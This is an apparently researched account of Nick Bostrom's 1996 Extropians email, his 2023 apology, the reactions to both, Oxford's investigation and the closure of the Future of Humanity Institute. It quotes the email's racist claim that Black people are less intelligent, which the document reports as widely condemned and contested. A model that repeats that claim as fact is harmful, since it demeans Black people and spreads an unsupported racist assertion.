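# Nick Bostrom's 1996 Email and the Closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

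## The institute, the email and the apology

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford. Its staff studied existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and other questions about the very long run. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with a small part of a donation of over £70 million from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. This first grant was enough to employ a few people for three years, according to Tom Ough's history for the magazine Asterisk, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy (the Faculty), which administered its money and contracts. Bostrom directed the institute until Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024.

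Bostrom and FHI mattered to the study of AI risk mostly because they started early. Bostrom was writing about machine intelligence as an existential risk by 2001. Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman praised his 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which considers what might happen if machines became more intelligent than people. Researchers at FHI were among the first to do empirical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. One of them, Jan Leike, later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. The Centre for the Governance of AI also began inside FHI.

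In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a racist email he had sent to a mailing list 26 years earlier. Oxford suspended and investigated him, and concluded that August that he was not a racist. It closed the institute eight months later.

### The thread and the email

Bostrom was 23 and a graduate student at the London School of Economics when he sent the 1996 email to the Extropians list, an unmoderated mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. Members argued about science fiction, future technology and society. In September 1996, a few weeks after the email, Bostrom argued there that a single malicious, fully developed AI could probably annihilate humanity within decades.

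The email was part of an argument about whether offending people is a good way to spread ideas. One member, David Musick, had told those who preferred to keep their human limitations that "ultimately, they will cost you your existence." Another member, Douglas Houts, thought sentences like this would frighten "luddites and conservatives" and set them further against the group. Max More (1996) responded to their exchange on 20 August in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #27*.

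Two days later, in *Offending People's Minds*, Musick (1996) explained that by offence he meant stating an idea bluntly, so that a listener who finds it ludicrous or frightening has to think to rebut it. He did not mean insults or ridicule, which close people's minds. He also cautioned that a listener who takes too much offence will stop listening.

Bostrom's email was a reply to Musick. The archive dates it 24 August 1996 but dates two answers to it 23 August, so at least one timestamp must be wrong and the exact day is uncertain. In *Re: Offending People's Minds*, Bostrom (1996) began by praising an "uncompromisingly objective" way of thinking and speaking, which he said he had always enjoyed. He said he liked a logically correct statement more if it was "counterintuitive and repugnant". His example was the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites." He continued, "I like that sentence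 and think it is true."

He had recently begun to think, however, that talking like this would not succeed with most people. They would take him for a "racist", which he understood to mean someone who disliked black people and thought it fair to treat them badly, and he denied both. He meant the sentence as a claim about averages. Based on what he had read (he named no source), he thought it probable that black people had a lower average IQ than humanity in general, and he thought IQ was highly correlated with what people normally mean by "smart" and "stupid". He said he might be wrong about the facts.

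He continued that most people would hear the sentence as a declaration of hatred for black people, which he wrote out using the N-word. He used the slur to show how others would understand him, not as his own name for black people, but he made the claim about intelligence in his own voice.

Bostrom finished with advice for Musick. He said that he and many others on the list would appreciate "unabashed objectivity", but that it might be "a less effective strategy" with people outside it. He thought it laudable to accustom people to "the offensiveness of truth", but warned that anyone who tried might suffer "some personal damage".

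Some members of the list objected almost at once. Sarah Marr (1996) told Bostrom that his first sentence contradicted itself, because nobody can speak with complete objectivity while also aiming at repugnance, which is a subjective feeling. She thought it naive to expect anyone to hear a word as emotive as "stupid" neutrally, and she worried that such talk could damage Extropianism as a whole. Fred Moulton (1996) objected to presenting Bostrom's example sentence as a "truth" at all, and suggested that people looking for offensive truths should try some about themselves.

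Bostrom defended his wording. About 22 hours after the email, going by the timestamps, he told Marr that if people used "stupid" as though it were not emotive, the emotive connotation "might wear off". Marr, whose reply preserves the remark, answered that gay people had reclaimed "queer" by using it of themselves, and thought that nothing similar would happen to a word that other people applied. On 26 August a member, Sunah Cherwin, asked why Bostrom could not pick a more precise word. He replied that emotionally loaded words too often replace arguments in debate, and that he would hate to honour that practice by "giving up the most expressive part of my language". The same day, in a passage that Marr quoted back to him, he suggested that an educator might hope to get many people to understand the difference between his two example sentences.

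On 30 August he tried a more logical defence, arguing that a statement about a group need not be true of each member. His example was a group made up of himself, his correspondent and everyone with an IQ under 85. The group is stupid, he said, but the two of them feel no worse for it. He wrote that his correspondent had perhaps read "Blacks are" as "All blacks are". The correspondent, Eric Watt Forste (1996), replied in *Re: Offending peaople's minds* that this was exactly the point at issue. Forste argued that someone who insists on speaking in ways he knows people will misread will get into trouble. Freeing such claims from their emotional baggage would take very careful speech at all times, and he doubted that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

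### How the email came out

The messages stayed in an online archive of the list, where Émile P. Torres came across the email in 2022. Torres had supported longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, until about 2019, and is now a critic of it. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (2023), Torres describes writing to everyone in the thread to ask whether the email was genuine. One of them confirmed that it was. Torres also asked Anders Sandberg, an FHI researcher who had worked with Bostrom for many years. Sandberg thought it was probably authentic and then, Torres infers, alerted Bostrom. Torres had been preparing a series of articles on longtermism and eugenics, and had meant to use the email only as background.

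Ough gives much the same account from Bostrom's side, saying that Bostrom learned somebody was about to publish the email and published it first. Bostrom named nobody in *Apology for an Old Email*. He wrote that he had "caught wind" of a person searching the archive for embarrassing material about people, and that he feared "smear campaigns" and wanted to get ahead of them.

Bostrom dated the apology 9 January 2023 and put it on his own website. He does not use Twitter, so Sandberg circulated it there, though the sources disagree about when. Ough gives 9 January, while Habiba Banu (2023), in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, gives 9 January for the apology and 11 January for Sandberg's thread. The later date is likelier, because Banu was writing at the time, on the forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective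 ways of doing good. Ough was writing nearly two years later and may have carried over the date on the document. Press reports soon followed, including The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing 'Disgusting' N-Word Mass Email* and Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*.

### What Bostrom wrote in the apology

About a third of the document comes before any apology. Bostrom described the Extropians list as a place with occasional interesting ideas and a great deal that was "silly, mistaken, or outright offensive", and said that he had contributed to all of these categories. He thought it would probably have been best if everything on it were forgotten, but he would instead "clean out my own closet" by presenting the worst thing he had written there. He then reproduced the email, saying beforehand only that the thread had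 been about offensive content and offensive styles of communication. The Daily Beast noted that he left the slur unredacted.

In his apology, Bostrom wrote, "I completely repudiate this disgusting email from 26 years ago," and said it did not accurately represent his views, "then or now". He called the use of the slur repulsive. He said he had apologised within 24 hours in 1996, and he apologised again "unreservedly".

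For now, the only evidence of that earlier apology is Bostrom's own word. The passages quoted above from his messages of 25, 26 and 30 August 1996 contain no apology, and in them he was still defending the example sentence or his choice of words. He may have apologised in a missing part of those messages, since several survive in the thread only as fragments in other people's replies, or he may have done so elsewhere in the archive or privately. He could also have apologised for the slur while standing by the rest.

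Bostrom then set out what he called his actual views. He wrote that provocative communication has a place, "but not like this!" He thought it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic health care leads to unequal social outcomes, "including sometimes disparities in skills and cognitive capacity". He called this a moral travesty that nobody should play down, and said that much of his charitable giving had gone to fighting it. He said he had given "many thousands of pounds", and listed recipients including GiveDirectly, the Black Health Alliance and the Iodine Global Network, which works against a nutritional deficiency that can impair children's mental development.

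Bostrom then asked whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability, but declined to answer. He wrote that it was not his area of expertise and that he had no particular interest in it. He took environmental causes as given and left it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genetic or epigenetic factors (epigenetic ones alter how genes work without altering the genes themselves) play any role "in addition to environmental factors". He did not return to the 1996 claim about average IQ or say separately whether he now thought it false.

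The longest passage of the apology is about eugenics, which Bostrom had not mentioned in the email. Torres attributes this to a series of articles then in preparation for Truthdig. Vice reported that Bostrom had also touched on the subject in his own work, where he once included "dysgenic pressures" in a list of existential risks. By this he meant that less intelligent people might have more children and so lower the intelligence of the species. He added that this might never happen, partly because genetic engineering could let parents make their children more intelligent.

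In the apology Bostrom asked himself whether he supported eugenics and answered, "No, not as the term is commonly understood." He wrote that people had committed some of the worst atrocities of the last century in its name. But he added that academic bioethicists sometimes use the word much more broadly, to include, for instance, the view that prospective parents undergoing IVF should have access to genetic screening, as they already do in Britain and the United States. He would favour some of the practices this wider meaning covers and oppose others. In general he supported wide parental choice, including some uses that would count as "enhancements" rather than "therapies", so far as that distinction makes sense. He referred readers to three of his papers on the ethics of enhancement and to a volume on the subject.

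He ended by pleading for people to engage open-mindedly with the arguments over genetic medicine instead of resorting to name-calling and slogans, "let alone" emails like his own. He called his email idiotic and offensive and apologised for it a second time. An extract from Oxford's findings of August 2023 now appears below his signature.

### Dates, 2020 to 2024

Most of these dates come from Ough.

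- **Late 2020:** Oxford stops FHI from hiring and restricts its fundraising (the freeze).
- **August 2021:** Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led FHI's Research Scholars Programme, resigns with a letter criticising Bostrom's management.
- **9 January 2023:** Bostrom dates the apology; Sandberg shares it on Twitter, probably on 11 January.
- **January 2023:** Oxford begins its investigation of Bostrom, whom it suspends while the inquiry runs.
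- **10 August 2023:** Oxford concludes that Bostrom is not a racist and that his apology was sincere.
- **16 April 2024:** Oxford closes FHI.

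## How effective altruists and academics judged the apology

Hardly anyone in the January 2023 debate defended the email's wording. People disagreed over whether Bostrom had taken back enough in the apology he published with it, and whether he should have brought up genetics and eugenics there at all. Much of the debate took place on the EA Forum, a website where effective altruists discuss their movement, and some participants had worked at FHI.

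### The Centre for Effective Altruism's statement

On 12 January the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that supports the movement, posted a four-sentence statement on the forum. The Centre said that all people count equally, and called this a core belief of effective altruism. It condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words", and rejected the racist language and the "callous discussion of ideas" that had harmed Black people.

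Readers disagreed about what the Centre was condemning. The user Habryka, who had been in the movement for almost ten years, complained the next morning that the statement could refer to the email or the apology, and that the Centre had linked to neither. He suspected the Centre of being vague on purpose to avoid endorsing or rejecting what Bostrom had written in the apology, which he said seemed "quite reasonable" to him and many others.

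Habryka also disputed the principle. In his view, effective altruists weigh people about equally because people's capacities for experience seem to differ very little, and any variation almost certainly does not match historical racist ideas. He argued that this is an empirical finding, and that the movement would have faced a real dilemma if the finding had been different. Another user, Amber Dawn, answered that "counting equally" means only that one person's wellbeing is no more important than another's. Someone who prioritizes saving the young can accept this, because the young have more wellbeing to lose. Habryka's comment reached 177 points and Amber Dawn's reached 187.

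Other people disliked how the Centre responded. One commenter accused it of "publicly knifing" a long-term colleague when it could have kept quiet. Another replied that leaders should expect more scrutiny than other people, and that a movement which protects them to preserve trust becomes unsafe for everyone else.

Shakeel Hashim, who had posted the statement for the Centre, replied on 20 January. In *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email*, Hashim (2023) explained that the Centre had drafted the statement as a short quotation for journalists and that posting it on the forum was a mistake. He had meant it as a reaction to the 1996 email and had not realised that anyone might read it otherwise. He also had not meant to imply that Bostrom denied that people count equally. He apologised for the missing link and the loose drafting, though he was still glad to have said something. The statement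 therefore shows that the Centre condemned the email, but it is poor evidence that the Centre rejected the apology.

### Critics and defenders on the forum

Banu condemned both the email and the apology. She thought the email would have been offensive in the 1990s as well as now, and that the view in it was wrong in "a harmful and reckless way". She found Bostrom's apology defensive and cowardly because he dwelt on the age of the email, other people's posts to the list and his fear of a smear. She wanted him to take responsibility and show that he understood the harm. She argued that anyone discussing race and intelligence needs to reckon with where the ideas came from, and pointed to about 60,000 sterilisations under American eugenics programmes and to the Nazi defendants who cited an American eugenicist at Nuremberg. She did not want to forbid the subject, and she accepted that people will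 sometimes be plainly wrong online.

The pseudonymous user titotal (2023) argued in *Does EA understand how to apologize for things?* that readers should judge an apology by how well it works as an apology, not by whether each sentence in it is accurate. In titotal's view, a good apology acknowledges the offence, explains what happened, expresses remorse and offers to make amends. By titotal's count, Bostrom devoted one paragraph out of nine to apologising and five to his current views about race, intelligence, genetics and eugenics. The count is slightly unfair, since only four paragraphs set out his views and the last of these ends with a second apology, but the proportions are roughly right. Bostrom also listed past donations but offered no new amends. One reader replied that these rules suit private relationships better than public ones, where an offer of amends can look like a cynical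 PR move.

A user called Cinera, a Black Nigerian living in Britain and training to work on AI safety, wrote the most popular defence of Bostrom among the posts gathered on the EA Forum's *Bostrom apology* page. Cinera first titled the post "I support Bostrom", but changed the title after a reader complained that it encouraged people to take sides. Cinera found the email distasteful but thought it pointless to judge Bostrom by something he had written as a student and had since disavowed. The apology slightly raised Cinera's opinion of Bostrom because, in Cinera's view, he had not swapped his real beliefs for more acceptable ones. Cinera thought this honesty especially valuable in someone who works on humanity's long-term strategy.

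Some commenters replied to Cinera that Bostrom could have written a much better apology without being dishonest, for instance by not opening with his fear of being smeared. Another Black commenter rejected the appeal to integrity altogether, arguing that nobody would praise the integrity of a Holocaust denier, and said that most Black people they had talked to about the matter were deeply hurt. Cinera agreed that the post expressed only its author's views.

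Ives Parr went much further in a post called "Criticizing Bostrom Stifles Honest Discussions and Encourages More Attacks". Parr thought that Bostrom had committed at most a minor transgression decades ago and owed nobody an apology. Parr said critics should target whoever had searched the archive, since spreading an upsetting email to condemn it upsets far more people than the original did. Parr also argued that if Bostrom is right about existential risk, attacks on people who work on it do enormous harm. Parr warned that if effective altruists denounce a colleague every time an old message turns up, they will encourage more searches and make people afraid to speak frankly. Parr then urged the movement to take up genetic enhancement, including of intelligence.

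Other writers took a position between these. *Some brief, off-the-cuff sociological reflections on the Bostrom email* approved of Bostrom not bending his beliefs to social pressure, but its author would not trust anyone who made such a blunt, unqualified statement to lead an institute concerned with humanity's future. It imagined surveys and tests that showed effective altruists to be harmful, racist, ugly and stupid, and argued that a decent person would report such results with care, without announcing that they liked a sentence stating them. The author added that this was not a verdict on Bostrom as he is now.

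The forum's scores suggest a divided readership. Banu's post had 231 points, Cinera's 156 and titotal's 151, while Parr's had minus 2 and no comments. The Centre's statement had only 12 points but drew 155 comments. The scores are weak evidence of how many people held each view, because readers choose which posts to open and vote on, and the same person could have approved of both Banu's and Cinera's. They do suggest that Parr's argument was not representative of what Bostrom's other defenders thought. A speaker on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, who used the case to show how fraught apologies are, also had the impression that opinion was split, in this case across the internet generally.

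### Oxford's philosophers and students

The Faculty published its response on 13 January. According to *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, the Faculty Board began with its commitment to academic freedom and said it did not moderate its members' opinions. It then said that there was no room for hate speech in the Faculty. It rejected "both the views themselves and the abhorrent language" in which they were originally expressed, referring to views that had come to light in the email and in the "recent apology". Unlike the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Board expressly included the apology. It did not say which views in the apology it meant, though Bostrom had written there about genetic screening and parental choice as well as differences between groups.

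The chair of the Board, whom Cherwell did not name, sent the same statement to all philosophy students. The chair told them where to find welfare support and said that the Faculty was committed to anti-racism. The Faculty also planned to invite students to a meeting about racial equity later in the term. According to an old copy of Wikipedia's article *Nick Bostrom*, the chair also told students she was "appalled and upset" by the email. The evidence for that phrase is weaker because it does not appear in Cherwell's account.

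Two students described their reactions to the email to Cherwell. Joyce Ekakoro, a third-year philosophy, politics and economics student, felt "uttermost disgust". She said it was hard enough to arrive at Oxford as part of a minority, and that it stung to find that someone who should be supporting students had viewed them like this. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a third-year classicist who also studied philosophy, was frightened that a person who could have taught her, or taught her teachers, would casually suggest that her race made her less intelligent. She felt that the department was protecting Bostrom more than its Black students. Most of the forum debate was about what Bostrom believed and how well he had apologised, but these students were asking whether they could expect the people who taught them to treat them fairly, which a more graceful apology might not have settled.

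### The charge against transhumanism and longtermism

A third group of critics thought the email and the apology mattered mainly as evidence about the ideas Bostrom was known for. Torres, who had found the email, described it in Truthdig as part of a return of eugenics through longtermism. The sociologist Linsey McGoey, writing in the socialist magazine Jacobin, thought the main problem was "the worldview underlying" the email, not its style. In her view, that worldview used spurious connections between IQ and intelligence to support racist assumptions.

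The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns against human genetic enhancement, quoted McGoey approvingly in *End of the Future of Humanity*, a post on its blog, Biopolitical Times. The group had been criticising Bostrom since at least 2006. It described effective altruism, longtermism, genetic enhancement and transhumanism as "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies".

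The email is weak evidence for so broad a charge. One member of a transhumanist list wrote it, and other members told him within days that he was wrong to do so. The critics have better evidence in Bostrom's published work, such as the reference to "dysgenic pressures" that Vice picked out, and in his long defence of genetic enhancement. But he defended enhancement on the grounds of parents' freedom to choose, which doesn't depend on any claim about race, and readers who object have to answer that argument. Parr's post gives the critics a little more evidence, since it moved directly from defending Bostrom to recommending that effective altruists study "dysgenics" and "eugenics", though its reception suggests that few forum readers wanted to do so.

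### Whether Bostrom withdrew the claim about IQ

Wikipedia's *Nick Bostrom* quotes Andrew Anthony of the Guardian, who wrote that Bostrom had "conspicuously failed to withdraw his central contention" about race and intelligence. Similarly, titotal compared the apology to that of a man who crudely calls someone's mother fat, then apologises for his language while observing that her body mass index really is well above average. In titotal's view, the man has made things worse, whether or not he is right about her body mass index.

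The analogy makes the apology sound worse than it was, because Bostrom never repeated the claim in it. He repudiated the whole email and wrote that it did not represent his views, "then or now". Read literally, this includes the claim about average IQ. But in 1996 he had written that he thought the sentence was true, so if the repudiation covers the claim, he was denying a belief he had plainly stated. If it doesn't, he may have been rejecting only the wording, or the contempt that people heard in it. The only part of the email he singled out as repulsive was the slur.

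Some of Bostrom's defenders, much like his critics, seem to have read him as still holding, or at least not ruling out, an unpopular view. Cinera's praise for his refusal to adopt more acceptable views makes sense only on that reading. *Brief note on why EA should be careful to remain inclusive* argued that Bostrom was right to apologise for needless offence, and should have done so more thoroughly and with more empathy, but that this was not the same as apologising for views he actually held.

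Some critics attributed more to him than he wrote. The Biopolitical Times piece stated that he "apparently" still believed the 1996 sentence, which he nowhere affirmed. The Oxford Blue's *Investigation launched into Oxford don's racist email* said that Bostrom claimed in the apology that there might be a disparity in cognitive capacity between white and black people. The passage is about disparities that result from unequal access to education, nutrients and health care, and does not mention race. Many critics wanted one more sentence in the apology. The acting director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre in FHI's own field, wrote on Twitter that the apology should have been "a clear and unequivocal disavowal of 'race science'".

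### Genetics and eugenics

Bostrom refused to say whether genes contribute to differences between groups. One forum user called this a "dog-whistle", a coded signal to people who believe they do. His defenders thought he was declining to judge a science he had not studied. One of them wrote that he would have been wrong to pretend to believe there were definitely no such differences.

The text of the apology gives some support to the charge of evasion. In 1996, Bostrom had been confident enough in what he had read to tell a mailing list what he thought about average IQ. In the apology, he wrote that he had no particular interest in the question, yet in the next paragraph he cited his own paper on cognitive enhancement, and in 2014 he and Carl Shulman had published another on selecting embryos for cognitive ability. These papers are about improving individuals, not comparing populations, so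 his statement may well be true, but it could still surprise a reader who knew them.

But modesty doesn't explain why he brought up genetics. His email had asserted a difference in average IQ without offering a cause. In the apology he raised the new question of whether genes played a part and then declined to answer it, which left his original claim unchanged. titotal thought he should have left genetics out, and blamed him for the arguments about race science that then filled the forum. One commenter disagreed, thinking he had to address the topic somehow after the 1996 email. He did have to address what he had said about IQ, but he could have done that without mentioning genes.

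Much the same applies to the apology's passage on eugenics. Titotal called it an "unrelated tangent" and asked readers to picture Bostrom reading it aloud to an average Black person. A defender answered that Bostrom was a bioethicist and was right to distinguish between the several meanings the word has in his field. The passage states his position fairly clearly, but including it in an apology for a racist email did him harm. He moved within a few lines from group differences in intelligence to embryo selection, which put the two subjects together for readers who feared a connection between them. Torres believes Bostrom was answering articles that Torres was preparing, but if so, most readers had no way of knowing it.

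### A statement made at 23

One forum user excused Bostrom as "essentially still a kid" when he wrote the email, and guessed that a bookish young man in the 1990s might not have known how people would react. Another user, aged 23, replied that we give young adults credit for their achievements and should be equally ready to blame them for their mistakes. The same user pointed out that Bostrom did know, because the email was about how people would react.

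Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at FHI, offered a related defence, that "levels of offensiveness change as cultural attitudes change." Biopolitical Times quotes this and rejects it. Sandberg's point is true in general, but it is a weaker defence in Bostrom's case because people on his own unmoderated list objected almost immediately.

Bostrom's age when he wrote the email still affects how strong it is as evidence about him in 2023. People change a lot in 26 years, and even some of his critics were reluctant to condemn him for the email alone. Banu wrote that she did not generally pick people apart for small, isolated mistakes in their past. She and titotal mostly judged the apology, which Bostrom wrote at 49, as the director of an institute, with time to ask colleagues for advice before publishing it.

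## Oxford's investigation and Bostrom's suspension

Oxford announced its investigation within days of the apology. A university spokesperson told Cherwell and The Daily Beast that the university and the Faculty were looking into the matter, and condemned "in the strongest terms possible" the views Bostrom had expressed "in his communications". The spokesperson said both their content and language conflicted with Oxford's commitment to diversity and equality.

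Oxford therefore publicly condemned Bostrom's views before it had finished investigating them. This is understandable for the email, since Bostrom had published the text himself and its wording was not in doubt. But the spokesperson referred to "communications", in the plural, which may have included the apology, and people were still arguing about what Bostrom had meant in it. The Faculty Board went further on 13 January, expressly rejecting views in both documents.

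The Faculty was an awkward choice of investigator because its board had just rejected Bostrom's views and it had been at odds with his institute for years over hiring, money and paperwork. Ough describes the inquiry as a joint one by the university and the Faculty, but neither he nor the spokesperson named the investigators or explained how the two bodies divided the work. The outcome favoured Bostrom, so any hostility towards him in the Faculty did not decide it.

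### The suspension and FHI's staff

Ough is the only source for the suspension. Oxford's spokesperson did not mention it in January, and neither did Cherwell or The Daily Beast, so it is unclear when it began. Ough relied mostly on former FHI staff, some of them unnamed. He sent Oxford detailed questions, and the university replied only with its existing statement on FHI's closure. Ough (2025) repeated his account of the suspension almost word for word in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a book about people who work on catastrophic risks. Bostrom hosts the chapter on his own website, which suggests that he does not seriously dispute it. But the chapter is often critical of Oxford, which serves his interests, so his hosting it only mildly supports the account.

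According to Ough, Oxford forbade Bostrom to contact his colleagues or do anything related to FHI while he was suspended. If the suspension began in January and lasted until the outcome of the investigation, FHI was without its director for about seven months. Ough does not give Oxford's reasons for these terms. Employers sometimes ban contact during an inquiry so that the person under investigation cannot influence witnesses, and colleagues such as Sandberg, who had circulated the apology, could have been witnesses.

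Bostrom seems to have obeyed. A former staff member told Ough that, "contrary to popular conception", Bostrom is "an extreme stickler for rules". FHI's staff apparently could not even count on him to keep running the institute through private messages, as a less scrupulous director might have.

The staff wanted Oxford to tell them the institute's status. Ough's sources say that the university refused to speak to the staff, saying this was a matter for the director. But Oxford had forbidden the director to deal with it. If the account is accurate, nobody at FHI could discuss the institute's future with the university during the suspension.

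Oxford may have had a better case than this suggests. It could not properly have discussed a confidential inquiry into Bostrom with his staff, and some of what they wanted to know may have depended on the result. It could still have appointed an acting director. Ough mentions none, and if there was one, the staff's complaint would be much weaker.

The suspension probably harmed FHI's administration more than its research. Bostrom and his researchers had always largely left each other alone, so the researchers could presumably carry on without him. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations jobs at FHI over five years and was at times his executive assistant, told Ough that she had knocked on his door only seven or eight times.

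Singh had left in June 2022, after a period of sometimes working 22-hour days, and the Faculty had replaced her with a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. Owen Cotton-Barratt had already complained in his 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. FHI therefore had few people ready to take over its negotiations with Oxford when Bostrom suddenly could not conduct them.

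### What Oxford told Bostrom

The investigation ended on 10 August 2023. The only known text of its outcome is an extract of fewer than 100 words, addressed to Bostrom, which he added below his signature on the apology. The university wrote, "we do not consider you to be a racist", and said it did not believe he held "racist views". It considered the January apology sincere. After an omission in the extract, the university said that his apology, his acknowledgement of the distress he had caused, and his appreciation of the care and time everyone had given to the process were genuine. It was also encouraged that he had begun "a journey of deep and meaningful reflection", which included "self-education".

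No fuller version has come to light from Bostrom, Oxford or a freedom of information request. Oxford does not appear to have publicly confirmed the extract either. Ough quotes the first sentence and attributes it to a representative of the university, but he may have taken it from Bostrom's website. The extract is still probably authentic, because Bostrom was working for Oxford when the investigation ended and it would have been reckless to invent a finding that his employer could easily deny.

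The words he left out are harder to assess. The quotation has a marked omission after its first sentence, and it opens with a lowercase "we", so that sentence may have begun earlier in the original. The missing words could be a formality, or they could criticise the email or the apology, as official letters often do just before giving good news. Nothing in the extract favours either possibility.

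In August 2023 Oxford said, in the present tense, that it did not consider Bostrom a racist. In the extract, it did not say whether he had been one in 1996 or whether the email was racist, so it could clear him without withdrawing its condemnation of what he had written. It is less clear how the finding fits with the Faculty Board's January statement, which had also rejected views in the apology. The board may have objected to views it did not regard as racist, such as those on genetic enhancement, or the investigators may have read the apology more charitably after hearing from Bostrom.

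The meaning of the finding also depends on how the investigators defined "racist views". If they used Bostrom's own definition from the 1996 email, which was about disliking black people and approving of their mistreatment, they could have cleared him even if he still believed that black people have a lower average IQ. If they counted that belief as racist, they must have concluded that he did not hold it. That conclusion would answer his critics' main complaint, that he never specifically withdrew the claim. The extract does not define the term, so it does not show which definition they used.

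In his published apology, Bostrom condemned the email but did not mention the distress it had caused readers. Given the remark about distress, he must have acknowledged it elsewhere, most likely to the investigators. Banu had wanted him to show that he understood the harm, and it seems that he later did so in private, to Oxford's satisfaction. The people he had distressed have not seen what he said. It is also not known what his self-education consisted of, or whether Oxford had asked for it.

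It is fair to treat the finding as real but limited evidence that Bostrom did not hold racist views in 2023. The investigators had months, and they evidently had statements from Bostrom that outsiders have not read. They were working for a university that had condemned his views in the strongest terms, so clearing him was not the obvious way to protect its reputation. But it is hard to establish what somebody believes, the extract contains no evidence, and a university may prefer a conciliatory end to a dispute with a well-known professor. The finding does not support his statement that he apologised within 24 hours in 1996, because the university referred only to the apology of January 2023.

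### Whether he had broken a rule

In the extract, Oxford gave its view of Bostrom's beliefs and sincerity. It did not say whether he had broken any rule, or which rule he might have broken, although universities usually investigate staff to find out whether they have done something wrong.

Disciplining Bostrom for the email would have been difficult, because he wrote it as a student at another university, years before Oxford employed him. He wrote the apology as an Oxford professor, but the University of Oxford's *Statute XII* (2002), which governs the discipline and dismissal of academic staff, gives them freedom within the law to question received wisdom and to put forward "controversial or unpopular opinions". (Oxford amended the statute in 2025, so the wording in force during the investigation may have differed a little.) The Faculty Board had said in January that it expected its members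 to meet "certain standards of behaviour", but neither its statement nor the extract identifies a standard that Bostrom failed to meet.

Other British universities have been more explicit. In March 2021 Adam Habib, director of the School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS) in London, spoke the N-word in full during a discussion with students, while trying to say that using it offensively was unacceptable. According to TimesLIVE's *Adam Habib 'is not racist' and will return to work next week* (2021), an external investigation found that he was wrong to say the word but that this "did not in itself make him a racist". SOAS's trustees released parts of the findings, and he was due back at work about two months after the incident. The investigators judged his conduct and his character separately, whereas only the judgement of character is public in Bostrom's case.

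After receiving many complaints about a blog by one of its academics, Nathan Cofnas, Cambridge directly addressed whether he had broken any rules. The University of Cambridge's *Statement on Disciplinary Investigation (Dr Cofnas)* announced that his published views, though many people saw them as offensive, had broken neither the law nor the university's free speech regulations. Readers can disagree with this conclusion, but they know what it was, and Cambridge did not have to decide whether Cofnas was a racist to reach it.

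Oxford could have published more while protecting confidentiality, if Bostrom had agreed. Goldsmiths, a college of the University of London, suspended two academics in July 2022 over an email to students, and an independent investigation found that there was "no case to answer". In its *Apology to Professor Des Freedman and Dr Gholam Khiabany* (2023), the college released the investigation's executive summary, redacted to protect confidentiality and personal data. Oxford has not said whether Bostrom also had no case to answer, or whether he returned with a warning or some other condition.

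### After the outcome

Few of Bostrom's critics seem to have responded to the outcome, perhaps because few heard about it. Oxford had announced the investigation to the press, but the result appeared at the bottom of a document that most of its readers had seen seven months earlier.

Biopolitical Times returned to the affair in April 2024, a week after FHI closed. Its post described Oxford as "trying to slide away from two decades of association with this kind of thinking" and said that Bostrom apparently still believed his 1996 sentence. It did not mention that Oxford had investigated and concluded that he held no racist views. There was a reasonable case for doubting that finding, given how little of it is public, and the post would have been stronger if it had made that case.

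The outcome does not answer many of the earlier objections. Somebody can be sincere and still apologise badly, and titotal objected mostly to what Bostrom had put into the apology and left out of it. The students who spoke to Cherwell had a different concern. Joyce Ekakoro had hoped that the university would act, and the Faculty had promised to develop its anti-racism work with guidance from Oxford's Race Equality Task Force. In the published extract, the university described Bostrom's acknowledgement of the distress he had caused as sincere, but did not say what it would do for the students he had upset.

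The outcome did not settle FHI's position either, which Oxford had been reviewing separately since before the email became public. A commenter in the EA Forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday* recalled being consulted, before the controversy began, in a review of the institute's place within the university and the options for it. The investigators' opinion of Bostrom's character could not resolve a dispute about how Oxford should house and manage his institute. Ough writes that Bostrom returned to his official duties after the August decision. FHI was still part of the Faculty at that point.

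## Whether the email helped to close the institute

The claim that the email helped to close FHI could mean that it caused the Faculty's hostility towards the institute, or that FHI would have survived without it. It could also mean something weaker, that the email hastened a closure that was coming anyway or made FHI harder to rescue. The claim about hostility is the easiest to test, because the Faculty had already been restricting FHI for over two years when Bostrom published the email.

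### The freeze

FHI was at its largest just before the pandemic. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, recalls about 40 staff, with desks crammed into every available space. In 2018 FHI received £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. The donation behind this grant was then the largest in the Faculty's history. FHI never spent much of it, which Sandberg blames on the Faculty's limited capacity to process new hires, and then on the freeze.

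The freeze began in late 2020 and, according to Ough, came as a shock to FHI, though some of the staff had anticipated it. In 2019 they had listed threats to the institute's existence in a shared document, and many of them suggested some form of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze.

A hiring freeze was especially dangerous for FHI because its contracts lasted only two or three years. Sandberg estimates that FHI offered extensions to only about 30% of its hires. This let it take risks on unusual candidates, but it had to keep recruiting to replace the people who left. In a personal essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg wrote that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire". The Faculty occasionally agreed to exceptions, but FHI would otherwise shrink without any further action from the Faculty.

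FHI's AI governance team, the largest in the institute, left in 2021 and became an independent organisation. Sandberg says it left to escape the Faculty's restrictions. By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen to its 2017 level. FHI also lost the ability to update its own website that year.

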